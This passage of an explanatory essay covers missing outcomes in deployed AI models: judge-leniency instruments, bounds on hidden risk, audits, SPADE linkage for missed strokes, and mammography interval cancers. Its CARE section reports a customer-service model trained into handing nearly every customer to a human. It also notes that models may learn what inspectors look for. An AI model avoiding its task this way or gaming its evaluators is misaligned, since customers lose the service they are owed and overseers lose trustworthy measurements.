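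Contraction works even if the judges acted on information that nobody wrote down. But it requires the judges to see similar defendants, so it fails if the court sends minor cases to the lenient judge. It also assumes the model would jail the 10 people the lenient judge jailed, and it can't test a model that would release more than 90. After deployment, contraction stops working if every doctor in a department follows the same model, because no doctor is then more lenient than another.

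Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, put the idea on a firmer footing. They treat the assignment to a judge as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether a defendant goes free but has no other connection with how that defendant would behave. With two judges who see equal numbers of defendants with the same file, the formula is

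true risk = (difference in the number released who skip trial) / (difference in the number released)

Take the earlier group of 200 defendants with identical files. Family members came to court for 100 of them, who have a 10% risk of skipping trial, and nobody came for the other 100, who have a 40% risk. The true risk is 25%. Here are two possible lenient judges, each compared with the strict one:

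| | Released, family came | Released, nobody came | Skipped trial | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 90 | 30 | 21 | |
| Lenient judge A | 100 | 40 | 26 | 5 / 20 = 25% |
| Lenient judge B | 100 | 80 | 42 | 21 / 60 = 35% |

Judge A releases 10 more people from each half, and the formula gives the right answer. Judge B's extra releases come mostly from the riskier half, so the formula's answer applies only to those people, not to the whole group. Judge B seems more realistic, because the strict judge has already released nearly everyone with family in court.

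Chen and colleagues proved that the formula is right only if the difference in leniency is unrelated to hidden risk, an assumption they consider too strong. Without it, they calculate a range for the true risk. Judge B released 180 people, of whom 42 skipped trial. The 20 who were not released might all have skipped, or none, so the true risk lies between 21% and 31%. That range contains the true 25% and rules out the estimate of 35%. With the strict judge's records alone, the range would be 10.5% to 50.5%. Chen and colleagues also give a way to train a model that performs well across such a range.

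### When all the experts agree

Comparing judges is useless for defendants whom no judge releases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that standard corrections for selective data require every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled. Cases that experts find easy rarely meet this requirement.

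One remedy is to trust the experts' judgment in cases where their decision is very unlikely to reveal the outcome. Researchers first train a model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small cut-off, such as 5%, they add the case to the training data with the experts' judgment as its label.

The researchers tested this method on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They used only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Adding labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff seldom dismissed a call with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that staff correctly dismissed every call except the most obvious ones. A model trained only on investigated calls now did poorly on the dismissed ones,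 and the added labels fixed this. Testing on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem.

The method fails when experts share a mistake. If every doctor believes that dizzy 30-year-olds don't have strokes and sends them all home, the method labels them all stroke-free, which amounts to the usual labelling rule for the emergency department. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the effect of shared misconceptions to future work.

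### Facts from outside the file

Balachandar and colleagues used outside medical knowledge to narrow the range of possible cancer rates among British women, which ran from 1.5% to 50.5%. Their model gives each woman a risk that depends on her file and on something unrecorded, and it assumes that a higher risk makes a test more likely. They added two constraints:

- The overall cancer rate is 2%, from published statistics. Since 51% of the women had a test and 3% of those had cancer, the rate among untested women has to be about 1%.
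- Some features affect testing only through risk. A woman's height, for instance, may affect her chance of cancer but shouldn't otherwise affect whether she gets a mammogram.

Without the first constraint, the model learned that cancer risk rises with age and then falls before 45, which contradicts the medical evidence. The data on tested women showed the same misleading pattern, because few women are tested at that age and those who are tend to be at high risk. With the constraint, the model learned a more plausible trend.

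Some untested women came to a later follow-up visit, which allowed a partial check. Among them, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The check could not include the women who didn't come back.

A known disease rate would also solve the emergency department's problem. If 2% of its 10,000 patients had a stroke, 24 strokes must be missing from the file. But this estimate is only as accurate as the published rate. The studies of dizzy patients that relied on discharge codes found stroke in 2.4%, which would imply 120 missed strokes and a sensitivity of 50%. The average across all the studies was 5.5%, which would imply 430 missed strokes and a sensitivity of 22%.

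The second constraint fails if the chosen feature affects testing for some other reason. Balachandar and colleagues did not apply it to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, all of which plausibly influence who gets a test.

### Leaving the answer as a range

Recently, some researchers have accepted that the missing outcomes can't be filled in and studied which decisions are safe without them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between accuracy for two groups of people and fairness between them. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

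Missing labels affect both the model's accuracy and the position of the frontier. Liu and colleagues work out whether any possible values of the missing labels would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, they can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. This result holds when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups receive each decision equally often. To locate the frontier exactly, they must assume that people with the same file have the same risk whether or not anyone observed their outcome, and that everyone had some chance of being observed. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

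*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) bounds a model's average loss in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In one example, a hospital doesn't know what happened to patients who later got care outside its network. The user must choose a number, Γ, that limits how far the odds of failure can differ between hidden and observed cases with identical files. Γ = 1 means the two have the same risk. With Γ = 2, if the observed risk is 50%, the hidden risk can be between 33% and 67%.

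Suppose the emergency department knew the outcomes of 4,500 of the 9,000 patients it sent home, including 40 strokes, and treated all 9,000 as having identical files. With Γ = 2, between 20 and 79 of the other 4,500 patients had strokes, so sensitivity is between 50% and 67%.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by hidden outcomes. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the certified range from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hidden outcomes accounted for 0.09 of the width at every sample size.

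Mansouri also took a set of loans whose repayment was known and hid more than half of the outcomes in a way that matched Γ = 3. The test compared pairs of models on their worst 5% of errors. With Γ set to 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and gave no ranking for the other 23. With Γ set to 1, which treats the hidden loans like the observed ones, the method ranked every pair in both this test and one on the worst 10% of errors, but 16 of those 120 rankings were wrong.

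The loan records can't show which Γ is right, so somebody has to defend the choice on other grounds. The emergency department has a more basic problem, because it doesn't know which outcomes it has observed. If it counts only the 56 returned strokes as observed, then every observed outcome among the patients it sent home is a stroke, and any finite Γ implies that the other 8,944 had strokes. To avoid this, it would need to know that some of the patients it sent home did not have strokes.

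A related proposal, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026), estimates how large a model's error could be in the whole population. The estimate improved when the researchers observed more of the variables that determined who entered the data, but it still did well with only one of them.

### Acting against the model in order to learn

An operator can also create new evidence. Exploration means acting against the model's advice in some cases in order to learn what happens.

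Suppose a lender breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay, and a certain group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so a model that uses this average would reject them all. If a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, 100 trial loans to the group lose 5 on average, but they almost certainly show which rate is correct. There is an even chance that it is 90%, in which case the next 1,000 loans earn 100 on average.

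Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out how long such a trial should last when applicants are indistinguishable and later profits count somewhat less than earlier ones. The best policy is to lend while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as the lender collects more outcomes. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extended the result to several types of applicant, each with its own threshold, and calculated how quickly the threshold rises.

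The best policy can still be permanently wrong about a group. Once the estimate of the group's repayment rate falls below the threshold, the lender stops lending to the group, gets no more data about it and so never starts again. An unlucky run of early defaults can therefore shut out a group that would have repaid. Wei found that always keeping some chance of accepting everyone is the best policy only if distant profits count as much as immediate ones.

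In the emergency department, exploration could mean scanning a random tenth of the 9,000 patients whom the model would send home. The 900 scans would find about 8 of the 80 strokes, and multiplying by ten would estimate the total without assuming anything about who returns. The estimate is rough, since 8 strokes among 900 patients is consistent with 35 to 157 among 9,000. The scans could also provide the data needed to raise the scores of a group stuck just below the threshold.

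These patients get more care than they would under the model's advice, although scans cost money and sometimes lead to false findings. Randomly withholding care from flagged patients is much harder to defend. About 12% of them are having a stroke, so sending home 100 at random would send home about 12 people who need urgent treatment. Yet some questions can be answered only by withholding something, such as how many patients would have gone into septic shock without the warning. A randomised trial may be acceptable if doctors don't know whether the treatment helps and patients consent, but not if its only purpose is to check a model's calibration.

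Wei's results also assume that accepting someone reveals the outcome. Suppose the hospital doubts that it needs to scan patients just above its 5% threshold, whose true risk is 5.1%. It sends 500 of them, chosen at random, home without a scan. About 25 have a stroke, but the hospital records only 70% of strokes, so it counts 18. It concludes that the risk is 3.6% and stops scanning the whole group. The experiment harmed patients and made the model worse, and a larger sample would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong number.

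A random scan avoids this problem because its result is available before the patient leaves, but an A/B test like Cursor's has the same weakness as the hospital's experiment.

### Models that are allowed to abstain

A model might do less harm if it could decline to predict and hand the case to a person. Yu and Blanchard (2026) study this option in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* and mention medical diagnosis as a possible use. In their setting, cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert any number of unusual ones. The learner predicts yes or no, or abstains. Its score counts wrong predictions on any case and abstentions on ordinary cases, but not abstentions on inserted cases.

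Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions when the adversary plans everything in advance. Over T cases, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its needless abstentions to the order of d · T^(1−α), where d measures how complex the possible rules are and α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 cases and α = 1/2, that is 100 mistakes and 100 · d needless abstentions, ignoring constant factors.

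Both papers include a version with "censored feedback", but there the term means that the learner receives the true answer after every prediction and not when it abstains. That suits one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a processor that predicts which branch of a program comes next and soon receives the correct answer.

The emergency department is in the opposite position. Abstaining would mean ordering a scan, which reveals the answer. Predicting "no stroke" sends the patient home, and the department may never learn whether the prediction was right. The guarantees depend on each mistake eliminating some of the possible rules, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make, but a mistake that nobody reports doesn't eliminate any.

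If every mistake had the same 70% chance of being reported, the learner would make an average of 1.4 mistakes for each one reported, which might be tolerable. But if patients from the far side of town always go elsewhere, mistakes about them are never reported, and the learner can repeat the same one forever. The theory also assumes that a fixed rule determines every answer, but two dizzy patients with identical files can have different outcomes.

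### What a random audit would find

The hospital could instead contact a random tenth of the 8,944 patients with no recorded stroke and ask what happened to them. If each call took 15 minutes, reaching these 894 people would take one full-time employee about six weeks.

Of the 24 unseen strokes, the audit would find 2.4 on average, or one for every 370 or so calls. The chance of finding none is 0.9^24, or about 8%. Multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate of the unseen total:

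| Strokes found | Chance | Estimated unseen strokes | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 21% | 10 | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 20 | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 30 | 58% |
| 4 | 13% | 40 | 56% |
| 5 or more | 9% | 50 or more | 53% or less |

If the audit finds no strokes, the hospital can still be fairly confident that sensitivity is at least 59%, because the chance of finding none would be below 5% if there were more than 28 unseen strokes. Without the audit or any assumption, the lower limit was 1.3%. To reduce the chance of finding none to 1%, the hospital would have to contact about 1,560 people.

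An audit this size is much better for measuring the model than for retraining it. Two or three extra strokes are too few to show which kinds of patient the hospital keeps losing, and weighting each one by ten would make the model depend heavily on a few individuals.

The hospital can find more strokes by calling a larger share of the high-scoring patients. Suppose 10 of the 24 unseen strokes are among the 1,000 patients with the highest scores. The hospital could call half of those patients and a twentieth of the rest, which takes about the same number of calls. It would find an average of 5.7 strokes instead of 2.4. But the estimate of the total would be slightly less precise, because each stroke found among the low-scoring patients would count as 20.

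Mansouri reports a larger benefit when the goal is to reduce uncertainty about the model's worst errors. In the loan data, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of that uncertainty. Choosing the outcomes that could most change the figure for those errors removed 61%. However, the calculation relies on the declared Γ, which a random audit doesn't need.

A random audit needs answers from nearly everyone it selects. Patients who had a severe stroke may not answer because they are in the hospital, unable to speak, or dead. If callers reach only half of the patients who had a stroke, the audit finds 1.2 strokes on average and has a 29% chance of finding none. If the hospital then counts the people who didn't answer as healthy, it repeats the error that the audit was meant to correct.

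## Getting outcomes back to the system that made the decision

A telephone audit can fail to reach the patients with the worst strokes, but the hospital that treated them has already recorded the diagnosis. Outcome linkage connects that record to the earlier decision.

When a patient later goes to a hospital across town, the two hospitals have to match their records. An insurance or national health number is more reliable for this than a name and birth date, because names can change with marriage or be misspelled. A failed match does the same damage as a lost outcome, since the patient looks healthy in the first hospital's records.

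Somebody then has to choose a follow-up window long enough to catch the late strokes but short enough to exclude unrelated ones.

The link also needs a rule for what counts as an error, and researchers don't agree on one. Khan and colleagues list five definitions in wide use. One requires a missed opportunity, meaning that the evidence for the right diagnosis was there at the time. Another also counts a correct diagnosis that nobody explained to the patient. These differences matter a great deal for judging a doctor, but a stroke model needs a simpler label, which is whether the patient was having a stroke at the visit. Under that label, a missed stroke counts as an error even if no doctor could have caught it.

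Finally, the outcome must be matched to the original decision. For this, the first hospital must have kept the patient's data as they stood that day, the score, the threshold, any override by the doctor and the version of the model. If the hospital installs a new version on 1 July, some strokes recorded in July will be in patients whom the old version cleared in June. Sorting strokes by the date they were recorded would wrongly attribute those errors to the new version.

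### Pairing a symptom with a disease

Newman-Toker led the development of Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), a method for finding missed diagnoses in large sets of billing records. It pairs a symptom with a disease that doctors are known to mistake for something harmless, such as dizziness with stroke. Researchers can look forward from patients sent home with a harmless diagnosis and count later strokes, or look back from stroke admissions and count earlier visits.

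In the running example, the look-forward rate is 80 out of 9,000, or 0.9%, which is close to what a discharged patient would want to know. The look-back rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, which is the model's miss rate. Relias Media's *SPADE Method Quantifies Potential Harm of Misdiagnosis* gives a real look-forward figure for sepsis. Patients with confusion or similar symptoms, or with fluid and electrolyte disorders, went home after 4,549 emergency visits, and 26 of those visits were followed by a sepsis admission within 30 days.

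The nine-state study by Newman-Toker and colleagues looked back from stroke admissions in 2009:

| | Number | Share of usable admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke admissions | 198,819 | |
| With complete and correct records | 187,188 | 100% |
| Sent home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days | 28,248 | 15.1% |
| Of these, with a diagnosis other than stroke or a related disease (potential miss) | 23,809 | 12.7% |
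| Of these, with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness (probable miss) | 2,243 | 1.2% |

The 15.1% and 12.7% are slightly too high, because a patient who went home twice seems to count twice. The last two rows differ tenfold only because they use different rules. Applied nationwide, the two rules give from 15,000 to 165,000 missed strokes and near-strokes a year. Neither count includes people who died at home, never went back to a hospital or had their stroke after day 30.

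Among stroke patients aged 18 to 44, 4.0% had a probable miss, compared with 0.6% of those aged 75 or over. Women and Black, Hispanic and Asian patients also had higher odds of a probable miss. Doctors more often send young people home when they are having a stroke, although strokes are rare at that age and a young dizzy patient is unlikely to be having one. Younger patients in New York were also more likely to return to a different hospital, so a single hospital may be least likely to learn of misses in the age group with the highest rate of them.

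Probable misses were most strongly associated with the department's admission rate that day. The odds of a probable miss were six times as high on the days with the lowest admission rates as on the days with the highest. Some of this difference is nearly inevitable, because a department that sends more patients home has more chances to send home someone who should have been admitted.

### Error or coincidence

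Some people who go home with a headache have an unrelated stroke three weeks later. To estimate how often, Newman-Toker and colleagues used comparison diagnoses, back pain and abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause. They compared how common each diagnosis was before a stroke admission with how common it was among all patients sent home:

| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Before a stroke admission | All patients sent home | Ratio |
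|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 3.67% | 1.53% | 2.40 |
| Headache | 5.13% | 2.65% | 1.94 |
| Back problems | 2.40% | 3.06% | 0.78 |
| Abdominal pain | 2.29% | 4.43% | 0.52 |

If dizziness and headache were only as common before a stroke as they are in general, they would have accounted for about 1,180 of the 28,248 visits. They accounted for 2,486, so nearly half of these "probable" misses could be coincidence. If the two complaints were instead under-represented to the same degree as back problems, the expected number would fall to about 920, or 37% of them. Both estimates are crude, because stroke patients are older than the average emergency patient and would have different complaints anyway.

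The timing of the visits is better evidence of missed strokes. Visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the 30 days before the stroke, as expected if they were coincidental, while visits for dizziness and headache clustered in the last few days. Visits with the remaining diagnoses, such as fatigue or chest pain, clustered similarly, so the 1.2% almost certainly leaves out some missed strokes.

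National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* describes a later measure that includes the comparison in each emergency department's score. It subtracts the stroke rate expected from longer follow-up from the rate within 30 days of a "benign dizziness" discharge. For example, if 10,000 such patients go home, 30 might be admitted with a stroke in the first 30 days and another 45 over the next 270 days. The later admissions average 5 per 30 days, so the excess is 25.

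This corrects for any extra risk that dizzy patients carry all year round, but it doesn't reveal which 25 of the 30 were errors. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* argues more generally that SPADE measures errors on average but is hard to interpret for an individual patient.

That is a serious limitation for retraining, which needs a label for each patient. Partial labels might get round it. If 20 of the 30 strokes came in the first week, when only about 1.2 would be expected by coincidence, each could enter the training data as 94% of a missed stroke. The other 10, with 3.8 expected by coincidence, would count as 62% each. The weights would still add up to 25 missed strokes, and nobody would have to decide which strokes were missed and which were coincidence. However, the weights depend on the assumption that strokes occurring later than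 these 30 are all coincidence.

### A tool that any hospital can run

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, released the first version of its SPADE software in December 2025, according to IHA's *New AHRQ SPADE Python Tool for diagnostic excellence*. It covers stroke and heart attack, in both directions, with windows of 7 and 30 days. The software uses only insurance claims, not medical records, and users can adapt it to other pairs (AHRQ, 2026).

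Johns Hopkins BIDS, the university's biomedical informatics group, which helped develop the tool, describes it as mainly for research within individual hospitals or health systems and warns that the cases it finds may not be errors. The focus on individual hospitals or systems is the bigger concern here, because the software can't link records it doesn't have. If the emergency department in the running example runs it on its own bills, it will find only 56 of the 80 missed strokes. An insurer's claims would include any of the other 24 that occurred in people it insures.

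AHRQ (2025) sells restricted access to databases that cover whole states, but these are better suited to national estimates than to updating models. The nine-state study was published in 2014 and described admissions from 2009. A hospital that retrains every year would have replaced its model several times between those years.

A single department would also collect cases slowly. At Kerber's rate, a department that sends home 5,000 dizzy patients a year would see about six strokes among them, so collecting 50 would take more than eight years, even with perfect linkage. Departments will have to pool their results to learn which kinds of patient their models miss.

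### How breast screening counts its misses

Interval cancers are breast cancers that screening may have missed. Doctors diagnose them between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after the screening found nothing. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published in The Lancet, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used counts of these cancers to measure the sensitivity of AI-supported screening in a randomised trial in southwest Sweden.

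In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring ones. Two radiologists then read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
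| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. Without data on interval cancers, a screening clinic would know that AI found more cancers but not what share of all cancers it found.

The tracing was simple. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) confirmed cancers found at screening by linking participants to the Regional Cancer Registry and reading the records of everyone called back for more tests. For interval cancers, they planned to wait until every woman had at least two years of follow-up, then another six months for late diagnoses to reach the registry.

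The model's decision doesn't affect whether a later cancer gets into the registry, whereas it does affect what gets into the emergency department's file. If the registry missed a tenth of interval cancers in both groups, measured sensitivity would be 82.1% and 75.8%. Both figures would be a little too high, but the gap between them would hardly change. Randomisation also helps because it made the two groups alike from the start.

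The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78%. This calculation counts finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient as a success. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain the gain but doesn't rule it out. The next screening round should provide more evidence, and Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the team plans to study it.

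Not every interval cancer is an error, because some tumours grow after the screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into those that showed nothing, those with minimal signs and those where the cancer had been missed. The trial team is now doing a similar review. The same problem arises when a stroke comes three weeks after a headache, but here the old image still exists and somebody can look at it again.

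*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Anyone who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had already caught would have seen a clear improvement that did not extend to interval cancers.

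The trial, which tested version 1.7 of the model, stopped enrolling women in December 2022 and reported its interval cancers about three years later, in January 2026.

### When the company keeps the records

A general-purpose chatbot has nothing like a cancer registry. The closest substitutes are in narrow jobs, such as customer service, where the company that runs the AI also records what happened. If the AI tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the company's system shows whether anybody issued one.

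Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system of this kind at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which answered its customers, with a smaller model of its own that would keep learning from its mistakes. It used two kinds of evidence:

- In simulated conversations, a program checks the state of the business records afterwards. A refund counts only if it took place, whatever the model told the customer.
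- In real conversations, no program can certify that everything went well. Another company's AI model inspects them around the clock, and its findings go through independent review before anyone treats them as failures.

Each confirmed failure then goes through what Jiang and colleagues call attribution, which determines whether the fault lies with the model, its written instructions or a broken tool. Only the model's own errors go into its training. Each training example ends at the first wrong decision and pairs it with a corrected one. The reviewers judge each case by the company policy in force on the day of the decision, because a refund allowed in March may break the rules in May.

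Here an order number serves the same purpose as the patient's insurance number, and the stored conversation identifies the decision and the version that made it. After five rounds of training, inspectors judged 1.97% of conversations bad, down from 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflicted. Before those five rounds, Keeta's model completed many more simulated cases than the same model without any customer-service training, yet inspectors confirmed more failures in its conversations. A company that checked only whether the refund went through would have missed those failures. When Jiang and colleagues tried a common training method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, the model ended up handing customers straight to a human and passed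 only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Composer's clarifying questions were a milder way of avoiding the task.

The 1.97% calls for some caution. It appears to come from test conversations, since Jiang and colleagues make the same comparison for a model that had never been trained for the job. The same kind of inspection that produced this figure also identifies the failures the model learns from, so the model may partly have learned what inspectors look for. The satisfaction scores come from real customers and support the same conclusion, but a customer who rates a chat doesn't yet know whether the money will arrive. A mistake that shows up in a bank statement a month later enters the feedback loop only if somebody connects it to the chat.

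### Tracing a flaw to the code that caused it

Programmers already keep much of the record that hospitals lack. Version control systems such as Git record which change last modified each line of code and who made it. Many coding agents label their changes as their own. Someone who repairs a flaw can often trace the faulty lines to the change that introduced them and see whether an agent wrote it. If the user with the backup script had kept it in such a system, the flaw repaired a week later would have been traceable to the model's answer.

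The link between a repair and the model that wrote the faulty code is easily lost. Code that a user copies out of a chat window has nothing in it to identify the model. Reformatting a file makes every line look new. Some flaws consist of a missing check, so there is no faulty line to trace. The model's developer also usually has no right to see the repair unless the user's project is public.

A count of flaws needs a comparison, just as the strokes did. If agents wrote 40% of a project's code and 50% of its traced flaws, the ratio is 1.25, which looks bad for the agents. If signatures go missing at random, the ratio stays the same, because both shares shrink together. If flawed code is more likely to be unsigned, perhaps because beginners paste it in from a chat, the ratio comes out too low. The comparison also needs to allow for age, because much of the agents' code may be only months old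 while the human code has been in use for years, so the agents' flaws have had less time to surface.

Even a fair ratio wouldn't show whether agents or people write worse code, since people may give agents the easy jobs or the tedious ones. It would be more useful for comparing two versions of the same agent on similar work.

### Duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this follow-up. Providers of "high-risk" systems must collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime and report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 if someone died. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most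 capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA once it learns that its medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have shorter deadlines for the cases they know about.

These reporting deadlines start running when somebody becomes aware of the harm. Nobody at the first hospital is aware of the 24 strokes across town, so those strokes don't trigger a deadline. A duty to collect data goes further than a duty to report, but it doesn't give access to another hospital's records.

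Reporting duties can even make a more harmful system look safer. Suppose one developer's system causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the developer follows up well enough to learn of 80% of these harms. A second developer's system causes serious harm twice as often, but that developer learns of only 20%. Per 10,000 cases, the first developer reports 8 incidents and the second reports 4. A regulator that compares reports without asking how each company looks for failures will conclude that the second system is safer.

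Logs may also be deleted before the outcome is known. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to catch a stroke within 30 days, but an interval cancer can appear two years after the mammogram. By then, a company that kept its logs only for the required period might know about the cancer but have no record of the system's decision to connect it to.

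### Privacy, cost and blame

Linkage means that someone learns what happens to a patient after the patient leaves. The Swedish trial shows that this can be acceptable to nearly everyone. The ethics authority waived written consent, the invitation letters explained the study, and women could opt out. Of 106,106 women screened, 172 did. An opt-in design would probably have lost many more, and those who took part might have differed from those who didn't.

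The first hospital also doesn't need to see the second one's whole file, because retraining requires little more than the outcome. A trusted third party could hold the identifiers and send back one fact, such as whether the patient had a stroke within 30 days. But with only a handful of strokes a year, even a "yes" would give staff information about a patient they may remember.

Outcomes are harder to collect for chatbots, because a company that wants to ask users a month later how the advice turned out has to keep the conversation and a way to reach them. Many users would reasonably object, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A company could ask for volunteers, but people who are embarrassed by how things went may be the least likely to volunteer.

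In medicine, linking patients' records to their later diagnoses makes errors less expensive to find, because fewer charts need reading. Khan and colleagues point out that reading charts takes a lot of time and clinical skill, which is why few hospitals do it routinely. At half an hour each, the charts of 10,000 discharged patients would take 5,000 hours to read. Linkage narrows these down to the 30 patients who had a stroke, whose charts would take 15 hours. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* reports that automatic searches for other warning signs, such as any unexpected return, flag many charts with nothing wrong in them. It proposes using SPADE to discard cases where the earlier symptom could not plausibly be linked to the later disease. Setting up the link costs more than reading the charts, and a single hospital has little reason to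 pay for a registry that mostly helps neighbouring hospitals.

Assigning blame is the hardest of the three for general-purpose AI. A stroke patient made one visit and got one decision, but someone whose small business fails may have asked a chatbot 200 questions over the previous year, ignored half of the answers and also taken advice from an accountant. If the chatbot's developer marks all 200 answers as failures, it will penalize many good ones, and blaming only the last answer before the business failed will probably single out the wrong one.

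The Swedish trial compared 82 interval cancers in one group with 93 in the other, so nobody had to decide which ones were the AI's fault. A chatbot company could likewise give two versions to a million randomly chosen users each. If 1,000 users of one version and 1,200 users of the other later came to serious harm, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But if the company heard about only a tenth of those cases, it would be comparing about 100 with 120, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. As with Cursor's A/B test, the comparison would also be misleading if one version's failures were harder to notice. Even with a clear result, the company would know which version to keep but wouldn't know which answers to correct.
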